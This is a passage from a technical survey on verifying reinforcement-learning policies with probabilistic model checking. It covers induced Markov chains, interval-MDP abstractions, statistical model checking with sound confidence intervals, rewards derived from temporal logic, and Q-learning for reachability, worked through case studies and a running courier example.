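| Avoidance: collision in under 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) |
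| Freeway: reach the other side of the road | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) |

The climber looks perfectly safe if it always takes its most likely action, but under its actual policy, the probability that it is eventually hit is 1.0. This property has no time limit, so the result does not show how soon the hit comes.

Which chain to check depends on how the policy is deployed. Some developers train a stochastic policy but deploy it so that it always takes its most likely action, and the smaller chain models this deployed policy exactly.

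### When the network selects an unavailable action

A network has one output for each action, whether or not the action is possible in the current state. An untrained or badly trained network can therefore select an action that the PRISM model does not allow. COOL-MC then substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order.

The result therefore applies to the network together with this rule. If the real robot responds differently to an impossible command, for example by stopping, its behaviour can differ from that of the chain. The substitute action may also be a poor choice. In the bridge-maintenance model below, the first action in the list is to do nothing to any bridge, so if a policy selects repairs that exceed the budget, no repairs are made.

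### Two case studies: blood platelets and bridges

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a case study named after the tool, exam­ines a policy that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets last only about five days, so ordering too many wastes them, while ordering too few causes shortages. The state consists of the weekday, the stock in each of five age groups, the pending order and a marker for the stage of the day. Demand is random, with a different average for each weekday. The policy is a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons.

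The full MDP has 1,684,220 states, while the chain for the main property has 5,209. Each day takes two steps in this model. Within 200 steps (100 days), the policy runs out of platelets with probability 0.029 and fills its storage completely with probability 0.0105.

This MDP is still small enough for Storm to solve without a policy, and the lowest possible probability of running out is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The trained policy's risk is roughly 90 million times as high. Poor training may be only part of the reason, because training penalised expired units as well as unmet demand, and a policy that minimised only the risk of running out would probably waste more units.

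Gross used an until formula to compute the probability that the stock stays at five units or more until it reaches zero, which was 0.015. About half of these shortages therefore come without any earlier period of low stock. The proportion that arrive suddenly may be higher, since the formula excludes runs in which the stock was low, recovered, and later fell to zero in a single day.

The chain also distinguishes impossible events from very rare ones. Seven order sizes never occur under this policy. An order of 19 units can occur, but the expected wait for the first one is about 400 million steps. Simulated runs would almost certainly include none of these eight order sizes.

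Gross (2026), in a second case study titled *COOL-MC*, turned to the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed), and all three share a budget that renews every four years. In each year the policy chooses for every bridge between doing nothing, minor maintenance, major maintenance and replacement. The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. The chains are much smaller:

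| Event within 20 years | Probability | States in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 0.0355 | 27,856 |
| A bridge reaches critical condition | 0.119 | 13,766 |
| A bridge reaches poor condition | 0.362 | 5,174 |
| The budget falls to zero | 0.0000012 | 27,033 |

The chain for poor condition is the smallest because exploration of a run stops once the event occurs, and bridges reach poor condition first. For each of the four events, some policy lowers the probability to 0. The trained policy almost never spends its whole budget, but one of its bridges fails in 3.55% of runs.

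Gross also tested a possible reason. Training rewarded the policy only for the 20 years of the plan, so it had no incentive to prevent damage that would appear afterwards. Gross changed the year in the network's input so that every year looked like one of the last four. The probability of a failure rose from 0.0355 to 0.0754, which suggests that the policy does less maintenance near the end. Most of the model's deterioration rates are invented, so these probabilities are not estimates for real bridges.

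### Why correct actions in most states are not enough

A simpler test would be to count how often the network's action in each state matches the best action. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, November 2026) reports both this measure and the exact probabilities, and the two often disagree.

The policies in this study are small neural networks whose weights a language model wrote, without any training. The language model receives the PRISM program and the requirement, works out a policy in words, and then writes the weights as numbers. This is possible because a few neurons can express a simple rule. For a whole number f, such as the fuel level, the two neurons in this expression test whether f is at least 3:

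relu(f − 2) − relu(f − 3)

Here relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so the result is 1 if f is 3 or more, and 0 if it is less. Another neuron can combine several such tests into one condition. Once the weights exist, the language model is no longer used to choose actions.

Gross tested two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, three times on each of three environments, which had 17, 8,560 and 14,551 states. In all 18 runs, the first network the language model produced reached the highest probability any policy can achieve.

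Some of these networks nevertheless chose the wrong action in most states. In the taxi environment, two of DeepSeek's three networks selected a best action in only 39% of the states, but completed both jobs with probability 1. Their mistakes were in states that don't affect the property from the starting position, such as those the taxi never enters.

The opposite case is more dangerous. Gross added a safety requirement that the taxi must finish both jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel:

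P≥1[¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2]

One network satisfied this with probability 1, although only 37.9% of its actions were correct. Gross then showed the language model the states with wrong actions and asked it to edit the weights. Accuracy rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the language model repaired the network and the probability returned to 1.

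A single mistake in the wrong state can make a policy fail a temporal property. For example, a robot in a corridor of 100 squares that moves forward on 99 of them and turns back on the other acts correctly in 99% of the states but never reaches the end. Accuracy gives every state the same weight, whereas the probability of a temporal property depends on which states the policy reaches and what follows from them, so neither number can be used in place of the other.

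Passing a check also covers only what happens before the property is decided. Gross took the six taxi networks written for two jobs, all of which had passed the two-job check perfectly, and checked them unchanged on a version with three jobs and 16,496 states. Four completed all three jobs with probability 1, and the other two did so with probability 0. Those two go wrong after the second job, when the two-job check has already stopped.

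The study is small, with three runs per combination and networks of at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the language models may have seen the environments during training. These limitations affect how far its success rate applies elsewhere, but not the counterexamples, since one network is enough for a counterexample.

### How quickly the number of states grows

The number of states limits this method far more than the size of the network. One benchmark of Gross and colleagues has an agent and two moving obstacles on a square grid. On a grid with n × n cells, each of the three can be in n² places, which makes n² × n² × n² = n⁶ combinations. These are the results on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

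| Grid | States in the chain | Transitions | Time to build | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1,000,000 | 29 million | 3,106 s | 226 s |
| 11 × 11 | 1,771,561 | 52 million | 3,909 s | 314 s |
| 12 × 12 | 2,985,984 | 89 million | 6,619 s | failed |

Adding one column and one row to the grid increases the number of states by about 70%, and adding a third obstacle to the 10 × 10 grid would multiply it by 100. Building the chain takes most of the time, since it requires querying the network in every state.

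Fixing the policy helps here mainly by removing transitions. The full MDP for the 10 × 10 grid has about 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on it. The number of states fell only from 1,077,628 to 1,000,000, because the policy doesn't affect where the obstacles go. A policy shrinks the model more when its actions determine more of the environment. In the platelet model, the number of states fell by more than 99%.

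### Continuous states: grouping them into regions

Listing the states is impossible when they contain real numbers. A pendulum's state, for example, is an angle and a speed of rotation, and both can take infinitely many values. The possible runs from one exact starting state over a few steps still form a finite chain, but a useful guarantee has to cover a range of starting states.

In 2020, Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem for short runs with an abstraction, a smaller model whose states each stand for many states of the original. Each abstract state is a box, such as all angles between 0 and 0.05 combined with all speeds between 0 and 0.1. The method builds the abstraction in five steps:

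1. Cover the starting states with boxes.
2. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the network's output over a whole box. If the bounds prove that the network selects the same action everywhere in the box, keep the box. Otherwise cut it in half and try again.
3. Compute a new box that contains every state to which this action can lead.
4. Repeat this for the chosen number of steps. If a box contains any failure state, count the whole box as a failure.
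5. Use PRISM to compute the maximum probability of failure.

Step 2 may divide a box into parts with different actions. The abstraction does not record which part the real system is in, so it represents the parts as different choices in an MDP. Taking the maximum probability of failure over these choices covers the worst case. The new box in step 3 usually contains some states that the system cannot reach, which can raise the computed probability of failure but not lower it. The result is therefore an upper bound on the true probability of failure for every starting state in the box.

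An upper bound can prove that a policy is safe but cannot prove that it is unsafe. If the bound is 0.01 and the requirement allows 0.02, the policy passes. If the bound is 0.3, the true probability could still be 0. Refinement can then help by splitting the doubtful starting boxes into smaller ones and repeating the calculation, which usually lowers the bound.

Bacci and Parker tested the method on two standard control problems, a pendulum and a cart-pole (a cart balancing a pole). They added a fault that executes an action twice with probability 0.2. For both problems, they could compute bounds for at most seven steps. The pendulum's abstraction grew to about 225,000 states after 50 refinements and took about 50 minutes. The cart-pole, which has four variables, needed about 75,000 states and 30 minutes. In both cases, the method found large regions of starting states with a bound at or close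 to 0.

### Interval MDPs for stochastic policies

This first method requires a network that selects one definite action. With a stochastic policy, the probability of each action can vary from point to point within a region. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities. (Limited data can also lead to such ranges, but here they come only from grouping states.)

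They find the ranges by describing the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable for each neuron records whether it is on or off. A solver then finds the highest and lowest score that each action can receive within the region, and these scores give bounds on the action's probability. This step depends on the network's size, unlike the queries in COOL-MC. The networks in these experiments had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons.

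The courier can illustrate the calculation. Suppose its network also reads the battery level, and for levels between 40% and 60% it drives fast with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The battery stays in this range for two attempts. One attempt then has these ranges:

| Result of one attempt | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 0.540 | 0.620 |
| Crashes | 0.014 | 0.022 |
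| Stays put | 0.358 | 0.446 |

The worst case for the first attempt combines the highest risk of a crash, 0.022, with the lowest chance of success, 0.540. The remaining 0.438 is the probability of staying put and facing the same risk again. The upper bound on the probability of a crash within two attempts is 0.022 + 0.438 × 0.022 = 0.0316.

No policy in the range has a risk quite this high. The highest risk comes from driving fast with probability 0.3 both times, which gives 0.022 + 0.358 × 0.022 = 0.0299. The interval MDP overestimates the risk because it combines the crash probability of one battery level with the success probability of another. If refinement splits the region into one part where the probability of driving fast is 0.1 to 0.2 and another where it is 0.2 to 0.3, the bound drops to 0.0308.

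Bacci and Parker keep splitting each region until the probability range for every action is narrower than a chosen threshold. To decide where to split, they sample 1,000 points in the region and look for the split that best separates high from low probabilities.

Their bounds varied widely with these settings. In one problem, a policy has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. The bound on the probability of failure was 0.63 with rectangular regions when new regions were merged into older ones that contained them. Without merging it was 0.006, and with octagonal regions it was 0. The policy was therefore safe over these 20 steps, and the 0.63 came entirely from the coarse abstraction. For a car that has to keep its distance from the one ahead, the bound over seven steps ranged from 0.031 to 0.62 depending on the settings.

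The pendulum was again the hardest problem. Over six steps, the bound on the probability of failure was 0.057, and the analysis used 14,726 abstract states and took 71 minutes. Attempts at a more precise abstraction did not finish within the three-hour limit.

These experiments are several years old, but the number of boxes remains a problem because it grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable had 100 slices, two variables would give 10,000 boxes and four would give 100 million. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, describes the same growth, though it says discrete abstractions provide strong guarantees. It also says that assuming such an abstraction can represent the environment faithfully is unrealistic in most cases.

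### Simulation from a known model

Statistical model checking estimates the probability from simulated runs. It needs to store only the current state, so its memory use does not grow with the number of states. It also works with continuous variables and recurrent networks.

The answer is an estimate with a stated error and confidence. One way to choose the number of runs uses a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959. After k independent runs, the probability that the estimate is wrong by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2kε²). Setting this equal to the permitted risk δ and solving for k gives

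k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The formula gives 3.689/0.0002, so 18,445 runs are enough. The number of runs does not depend on the size of the model, but reducing the error to 0.001 requires 100 times as many.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval instead. This interval contains every probability for which the observed number of successes would not be surprisingly high or low. For the same error and confidence, it needs at most 9,701 runs, with the worst case occurring when the true probability is near 0.5. For probabilities near 0 or 1, the same number of runs gives a much narrower interval. If 9,511 of 9,701 runs of the always-slow courier succeed, the interval is about 0.977 to 0.983, above the required 0.97.

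The two intervals are sound, meaning that they contain the true value with at least the stated probability. The standard textbook interval, which assumes normally distributed estimates, is not sound. Suppose a policy fails on average once in 1,000 runs, and a tester simulates 500 runs. The probability that none of them fails is 0.61. In that case the 95% textbook interval runs from 0 to 0, so it misses the true value in at least 61% of such tests. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the same data runs from 0 to 0.0074. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing policies under noise, uses Clopper-Pearson for this reason. It also draws the starting state and all the noise afresh for each run, because the guarantee requires independent runs.

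Another mistake is to calculate an interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. A lucky series of runs without failures produces a narrow interval early, so the procedure tends to stop when its estimate is too optimistic. Even a sound interval loses its guarantee when used this way.

Budde and colleagues found such problems in many tools. Five of the eight tools that let users fix the number of runs used a sound method by default. Only two of the ten that let users fix the error did, and both used Okamoto's less efficient bound. PRISM's defaults were unsound in both settings. Budde and colleagues added sound methods to their own tool, modes. More recent work includes *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026). A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that are all valid together, so users can look at the results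 after every run and stop whenever they like.

Unbounded properties, which have no step limit, are also difficult to check by simulation because every simulated run has to end. The outcome is clear once the courier has reached the goal or crashed. But if it is still driving after 10,000 steps, it may yet arrive, or it may be stuck in a part of the map with no way out. The program can detect such traps by remembering the states it has visited, but then it loses the memory savings of simulation. Many simulation tools therefore accept only properties with a step limit.

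For models that fit in memory, building the chain can take less computation than simulation and give a more precise result. The platelet policy needs a chain of 5,209 states. Simulating the policy for 18,445 runs of 200 steps would take about 3.7 million steps and give an error of up to 0.01, almost as large as the 0.0105 probability of full storage.

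## Can a learned value function replace the check?

An exact value function could replace the check if the only reward were 1 for reaching the goal and nothing were discounted, because the value would then equal the probability of reaching the goal. But training usually discounts rewards, often adds other rewards, and always stops before the estimates are exact. Any of these can make the value differ from the probability, and can also lead the learner to a different policy.

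### The same equation with a discount

With a reward of 1 on entering the goal, the value of a state under a policy π solves

V(s) = Σ_s′ T_π(s, s′) · (r(s′) + γ · V(s′))

where r(s′) is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and V is 0 once the run has ended. This is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of its possible successors. With γ = 1 it gives the same probabilities as the model checker's equations. For always-fast driving at γ = 0.9, the equation is v = 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.05v, so v = 0.90/0.955 = 0.942.

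| Discount γ | Always fast | Always slow | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.942 | 0.894 | fast |
| 0.95 | 0.945 | 0.935 | fast |
| 0.99 | 0.947 | 0.971 | slow |
| 1 | 0.947 | 0.980 | slow |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the learner chooses fast driving, which fails the requirement of 0.97. It chooses slow driving only when γ is above 0.40/0.416, or about 0.96. Discounting by 0.9 is equivalent to cancelling the delivery with probability 0.1 after every attempt that leaves the courier on the road. Slow driving needs more attempts, so more of its deliveries are cancelled.

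A discount that works for this courier can fail for a similar one. Suppose slow driving crashes with probability 0.026 and reaches the goal with probability 0.484. It is still the better policy, with a success probability of 0.949, but the discounted values now rank it first only when γ is above 0.998. Choosing a safe discount therefore requires some knowledge of the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues proved in 2022 that no general translation from reaching a goal to discounted reward preserves optimality, or even near-optimality, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026).

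Discounting can only lower the computed probability of an event. This makes estimates of reaching the goal conservative, but it can understate the risk of a crash, which is a problem for any safety critic (a network that estimates future failures) trained with a discount. For example, a robot that crashes with probability 0.001 at every step will eventually crash with probability 1, but at γ = 0.99 the discounted probability is only 0.091.

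### Rewards that trade safety against speed

Many reward functions also penalize time. Suppose each of the courier's attempts reduces the reward by 0.04, with no discounting. Always-fast takes 1.05 attempts on average and has a value of 0.947 − 0.042 = 0.905. Always-slow takes 1.96 attempts and has a value of 0.980 − 0.078 = 0.902. The learner picks fast driving by a margin of 0.003, although a crash is 2.7 times as likely.

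A penalty of 1 for a crash would restore the preference for slow driving, but only if the penalty for each attempt is less than about 0.073. Such a reward can reasonably express what the operator wants, but its value isn't a probability. Nobody can recover the crash risk from a total of 0.905 without knowing how much of it came from deliveries, crashes and delays.

### Turning a temporal formula into a reward

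One can derive the reward from the formula instead of designing it by hand. This starts from the product of the MDP and automaton that model checkers use for LTL. A run of the product satisfies the formula if it takes certain accepting transitions infinitely often.

The automaton must not depend on knowing the future. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) defines an automaton as good for MDPs if, on every MDP, the best probability of acceptance in the product equals the best probability of satisfying the formula. The paper's counterexample is an automaton that has to guess whether the next symbol will be a or b. It accepts every sequence, because some series of guesses is always right. But if a fair coin determines the symbols, a policy cannot keep guessing correctly, so the probability of acceptance in the product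 is 0, while the true probability of satisfying the formula is 1.

The standard remedy is to use limit-deterministic automata, which stop guessing once they enter their final part. The usual constructions are good for MDPs, and their simple acceptance rule is easier to turn into rewards than the rules of fully deterministic automata.

Two correct automata can differ greatly in how well they help a learner train. Extra wrong choices do little harm to a model checker, which works backwards from the accepting parts of the product, but a learner has to try them. *Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) tested this with the tool of the same name on the formula (F G x) ∨ (G F y), in a model where early observations point to the wrong half of the formula. After 2,000 episodes, an automaton that let the learner correct an early commitment reliably led to a policy that satisfied the formula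 with probability 1. An equivalent automaton that didn't allow this correction mostly led to policies that satisfied it with probability 0.5.

The obvious reward, 1 for each accepting transition, can favor the wrong action, as Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) showed in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. (Omega-regular objectives are a class that includes everything LTL can express.) In their example, one action satisfies the formula with certainty, while another satisfies it only with probability p but then collects rewards more often. If p is above 1/2, the risky action has the higher average reward. This happens because the reward depends on how often accepting transitions occur, while the formula requires only that they never stop.

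They therefore pay only once. Each accepting transition leads with a small probability 1 − ζ to an extra final state, which is the only source of reward. A run that keeps taking accepting transitions reaches this state with probability 1, however rare those transitions are. A run that takes only a few and then stops violates the formula but may be paid by accident. If a is a policy's true satisfaction probability and f the expected number of accepting transitions before its runs settle into their final behaviour, the probability p of being paid satisfies

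a ≤ p ≤ a + (1 − ζ) · f

By the main theorem, if ζ is above some threshold, every policy that maximises p also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. A value of ζ is high enough if (1 − ζ) · f is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, even for the policy with the largest f. The largest f and the gap both depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know.

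An experiment in the same paper shows that a learned value can be far from the true satisfaction probability. The agent chooses between two long chains of states. The first has many accepting transitions but ends where there are none, so its true satisfaction probability is 0. The second has accepting transitions only at its end, and its probability is 1. At low ζ, the values learned by Q-learning for the two chains were about equal after 20,000 episodes. The resulting policy chose between them at random, and the model checker computed its satisfaction probability as 0.5. The learned value of the first chain fell to 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

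A run that takes 20 accepting transitions has a 1 − ζ^20 chance of an accidental reward, which is 0.88 at ζ = 0.9 and still 0.18 at ζ = 0.99. Raising ζ to 0.9999 almost removes the error, but a run that satisfies the formula then needs 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it receives a reward. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) identifies these late rewards and the long episodes they require as the drawback of the approach.

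Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, use a different scheme. Their automata can have several accepting sets, and a run must visit every set infinitely often. The agent gets a reward for visiting a set, then no more for that set until it has visited all the others. By their theorem, a policy that maximises the expected reward also maximises the satisfaction probability.

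That claim is disputed. In a version of the earlier counterexample, a certain route gives a reward at every third step, and a gamble gives the same reward at every step but only with probability p. The certain route has the higher discounted value only if γ²/(1 + γ + γ²) is greater than p. The left side stays below 1/3 for every γ below 1, so no discount below 1 works once p reaches 1/3. Hasanbeig and colleagues reply that their method also allows γ = 1, and calculate that the certain route then has the higher value. But their calculation compares n chances of reward on each route, which take 3n steps on the certain route and n steps on the gamble. Over episodes of equal length, the gamble still has the higher expected reward whenever p is above 1/3. Shao and Kwiatkowska list the method among those with good empirical results, separately from those with optimality guarantees.

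Average reward per step is an alternative to discounting. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, prove convergence for objectives such as G F A, which no finite beginning of a run can spoil. They assume the agent can get from any state to any other, which isn't true of a courier that can crash for good. In their benchmarks, the method outperformed competing methods based on discounting.

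### Convergence without a stopping rule

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It is model-free, meaning it never estimates the transition probabilities. By a classical theorem, the estimates converge to the exact values with probability 1 if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the updates shrink at a suitable rate.

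This guarantee holds only in the limit. It does not bound the error after a million steps, and the learner cannot compute that error without the limit itself. Waiting for the estimates to settle does not help, because they can settle while still wrong. A common rule moves the estimate 1/N of the way to the new target on the Nth visit. If values lie between 0 and 1, every update after the 1,000th visit is then smaller than 0.001, even if the estimate is wrong.

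If the reward is slightly wrong, for example because ζ is too low, the estimates converge to the wrong number. Shao and Kwiatkowska point out that earlier schemes mostly prove only that suitable parameters exist, or give bounds so strict that learning becomes inefficient.

### Learning to reach a goal without a discount

Two results from 2026 remove the discount and directly learn the probability of reaching a goal. Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm estimates a model in stages. In stage k, it assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2^k. It then simulates enough runs that, if the assumption is right, it finds a policy within 1/2^k of the best with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.

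With probability 1, every policy the algorithm returns after some stage is optimal. There are only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a gap between the best value and the next best. Once 1/2^k is smaller than this gap, any such policy whose value is within 1/2^k of the best must be optimal. The permitted error probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

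For the courier, the smallest probability is 0.01 and the gap is 0.033, so the proof's conditions hold from stage 7. A learner without the courier's table could not work out that stage. Palasamudram and colleagues derive a lower bound on the gap from the size of the MDP and the denominators of its probabilities. But for the courier's three states and two driving actions, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻³⁰, which would delay the guarantee until stage 98.

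The algorithm found a good policy long before its upper and lower bounds on the value were tight enough to establish how good the policy was. In experiments on nine standard models, the policy reached its final success probability at a median of stage 2. On one of these models, the dining philosophers, the bounds began to converge only around stage 16.

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, achieve a similar guarantee without estimating a model. Their algorithm, Quasar, is Q-learning without discounting, with values fixed at 1 at the goal and 0 in the other final states. They prove that the estimates converge to the true maximum probabilities of reaching the goal, and that choosing the action with the highest estimate becomes exactly optimal after a finite but unknown time.

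In ordinary Q-learning, the discount shrinks errors by a factor of γ in every exact update. The proof has to replace this discount, so Chang and Bansal use T, the longest expected time that any policy can take to end a run. They show that errors, weighted by this time, shrink by a factor of 1 − 1/T. For the courier, T is 1.96 attempts, so the factor is 0.49.

This requires T to be finite, so the MDP must have no end component outside its final states. (The "MEC" in the title stands for maximal end component.) The courier with a "wait" action violates this condition. Waiting once and then driving slowly succeeds with probability 0.980, the same as driving slowly at once, so "wait" and "slow" have equal exact values. A policy that breaks the tie in favour of waiting never delivers anything, even though the value function it uses is correct.

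Merging each end component into a single state removes the problem, and Chang and Bansal did this for three of their nine benchmark models before training. But finding the end components requires knowing which states each action can lead to, and a learner in an unknown environment does not know this.

The better of Quasar's two versions updates each episode backwards from its end. Within the 36-hour limit, its final error was at most 0.0005 on all nine models, while the staged algorithm kept its error below 0.01 on only two. Three details qualify this success:

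- On six of the models the true maximum is 1. A first visit overwrites the estimate completely, so a single successful episode can set the starting value to 1. That is correct here, but the same would happen if the true probability were 0.5.
- On the model zeroconf, the true probability is 0.00002 and the final error is also 0.00002, as if the estimate had never left its initial value of 0. This counts as an error below 0.01 after one sample, but it would be useless for checking a limit on rare failures.
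- Chang and Bansal computed the true values beforehand and used the remaining error to decide when to stop training. Outside a benchmark, nobody has this information.

Quasar's other version has the same convergence theorem but updates the estimates during the episode. On the firewire model, its error was still 1.0 after 280 million samples, although the true probability is 1 and every episode reached the goal. The goal's value had to propagate back through at least 76 steps, and averaging slowed this at each step.

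### Checking PCTL formulas by Q-learning

An earlier method, from *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Roohi and colleagues, 2020), did include a stopping rule. It keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound for every action in every state, instead of a single estimate. The algorithm samples the action with the highest upper bound, so it soon stops sampling clearly inferior actions. To check whether the maximum probability is below a threshold, it stops and returns "yes" once the upper bound for the starting state falls below the threshold, or "no" once the lower bound rises above it.

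For a property with a step limit, the algorithm stops with probability 1, and the user can set the maximum probability of a wrong answer. For an unbounded property, it checks the formula and its negation together over increasingly long horizons until one of them is decided. The method assumes that the true probability differs from the threshold, because otherwise sampling might never produce an answer. For unbounded properties, it also requires knowing which transitions are possible.

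Wang and colleagues compared the answers with PRISM's on ten random MDPs with 3 to 40 states and on nine models of a dice program with up to 1,369 states. Each model was tested with one threshold below PRISM's value and one above it, and all the answers were correct. These are the results for the largest random MDP, with a limit of 10 steps and a PRISM value of 0.167:

| Claim about the maximum | Answer | Iterations | Time |
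|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.08 | false | 390 | 27 s |
| below 0.26 | true | 30,949 | 2,122 s |

One sufficiently successful policy is enough to disprove such a claim, but proving it requires covering every policy. The thresholds in these tests were also fairly easy to check because they were 0.05 to 0.11 away from the true value. Checking a threshold with a margin of 0.01, like that of the always-slow courier, would take about 100 times as many samples as checking one with a margin of 0.1.

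### Extracting the policy and checking it

When a model is available, the practical approach is to use the value function only to select actions. Choosing the highest-valued action in each state, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, defines a policy that a model checker can verify like any other.

Mungojerrie automatically reads a PRISM model, trains a policy on rewards derived from the formula, builds the chain for that policy and checks it. Hasanbeig and colleagues recommend PRISM for the check, and one of their cases shows why the check matters. A robot with unreliable steering had to keep visiting two places forever without hitting an obstacle. Q-learning produced a policy after 800,000 episodes, but its probability of meeting this requirement was 0 because every trip risked a collision.

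Errors in the learned values don't affect the check as long as the best action still ranks first. At a discount of 0.99, the courier's learner underestimates slow driving at 0.971 but still picks the right policy, and the checker returns the correct 0.980. At a discount of 0.9, it picks fast driving, and the checker returns 0.947, which reveals the mistake. The checker needs the transition probabilities, which model-free learning is designed not to need.

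## What can be shown when the transition probabilities are learned from data?

For most real systems, nobody knows the exact transition probabilities, so engineers have to estimate them by trying the actions and counting the results. If 450 of 900 slow attempts reach the goal, the true probability is probably close to 0.5, but 0.48 and 0.52 would also fit the data. A model checker can account for this uncertainty if it receives a range for each probability instead of a single number. Its answer is then also a range, with a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee that the answer is within a stated error of the true value with at least a stated confidence, such as 95%.

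### What the checker knows in advance

The literature distinguishes three settings by what the checker knows before it sees any data:

| Setting | Support (which next states are possible) | Transition probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | known | known |
| Grey-box | known | unknown |
| Black-box | unknown | unknown |

The courier model is white-box because its table gives the transition probabilities. In the grey-box setting, the checker is given the possible outcomes of a slow attempt (reaching the goal, crashing or returning to the start) but not their probabilities. In the black-box setting, it is not given the outcomes either, and learns that a crash is possible only when one occurs. Guarantees for unbounded properties then need an extra assumption, usually a lower bound on every non-zero probability.

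*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* points out that access to data is a separate matter. In the most convenient case, the algorithm can try any action in any state. More often, it can only start runs from the initial state and choose actions along the way, so it gets few samples from states that are hard to reach. With a fixed set of past data, it can still compute a valid range but cannot narrow it by collecting more. In all three cases, the algorithm must be able to observe the system's current state.

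### Sample, infer, solve

Most methods for unbounded properties repeat the same loop:

1. **Sample.** Run the system and count how often each action in each state led to each next state.
2. **Infer.** Turn the counts into a confidence interval for every transition probability. The result is an interval MDP.
3. **Solve.** Compute the probability of meeting the requirement in the worst and the best model that the intervals allow.
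4. **Repeat** until the two bounds are close enough.

Every interval has some chance of missing the true probability, so the user sets a total error probability δ, and the algorithm divides it equally among the intervals. With m uncertain transitions, each interval gets δ/m. The probability that at least one interval is wrong is then at most δ, even if the errors depend on one another. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, describe the standard version, which divides δ by the number of all combinations of state, action and next state. A checker that knows which transitions are possible can leave out the impossible combinations, so each interval gets a larger share of δ. For the always-slow courier, three transitions are uncertain, so a δ of 0.05 gives each interval about 0.0167.

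Suppose the second step produces these intervals for slow driving:

| Result of one slow attempt | True probability | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 0.50 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| Crashes | 0.01 | 0.004 to 0.02 |
| Stays put | 0.49 | 0.45 to 0.53 |

About 900 attempts with 450 deliveries and 9 crashes would give intervals close to these, using the Clopper-Pearson method and the divided budget.

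The third step uses value iteration with an opponent, called nature, who picks the probabilities. The robust Bellman equation for the worst case is

V(s) = max_a min_{μ ∈ P(s, a)} Σ_s′ μ(s′) · V(s′)

where P(s, a) contains every distribution over next states that respects the intervals. The policy picks the action, and nature then picks the distribution μ that is worst for it. Finding μ takes only a few additions:

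1. Give each next state its lower bound. For slow driving, these add up to 0.46 + 0.004 + 0.45 = 0.914, which leaves 0.086 to distribute.
2. Give as much as possible to the next state with the lowest value. The crash state takes 0.016 and reaches its upper bound of 0.02.
3. Move on to the next lowest. Staying put takes the remaining 0.070 and ends at 0.52, while the goal keeps 0.46.

In the worst case, the courier's success probability x therefore satisfies x = 0.46 + 0.52x, so x = 0.46/0.48 = 0.958. The best case assigns probability to the goal first, giving 0.54 to the goal, 0.456 to staying put and 0.004 to a crash, so x = 0.54/0.544 = 0.993.

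| Required probability of reaching the goal | Verdict for always-slow |
|---|---|
| at least 0.95 | holds, because the worst case is 0.958 |
| at least 0.97 | undecided |
| at least 0.995 | fails, because the best case is 0.993 |

The first and last verdicts can be wrong only if an interval does not contain its true probability, which happens for at most 5% of data sets. Showing that the requirement of 0.97 is met takes more data. The true value is 0.980, and about 3,500 attempts would be enough if the observed frequencies matched the true probabilities.

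If the intervals cover the whole MDP and contain all the true probabilities, the bounds hold for every policy at once. A user can therefore choose the policy with the best worst-case bound after looking at the data, and the guarantee still holds. A guarantee based on ordinary test runs needs a correction for this choice, because the best of 100 tested policies may have scored highest by chance.

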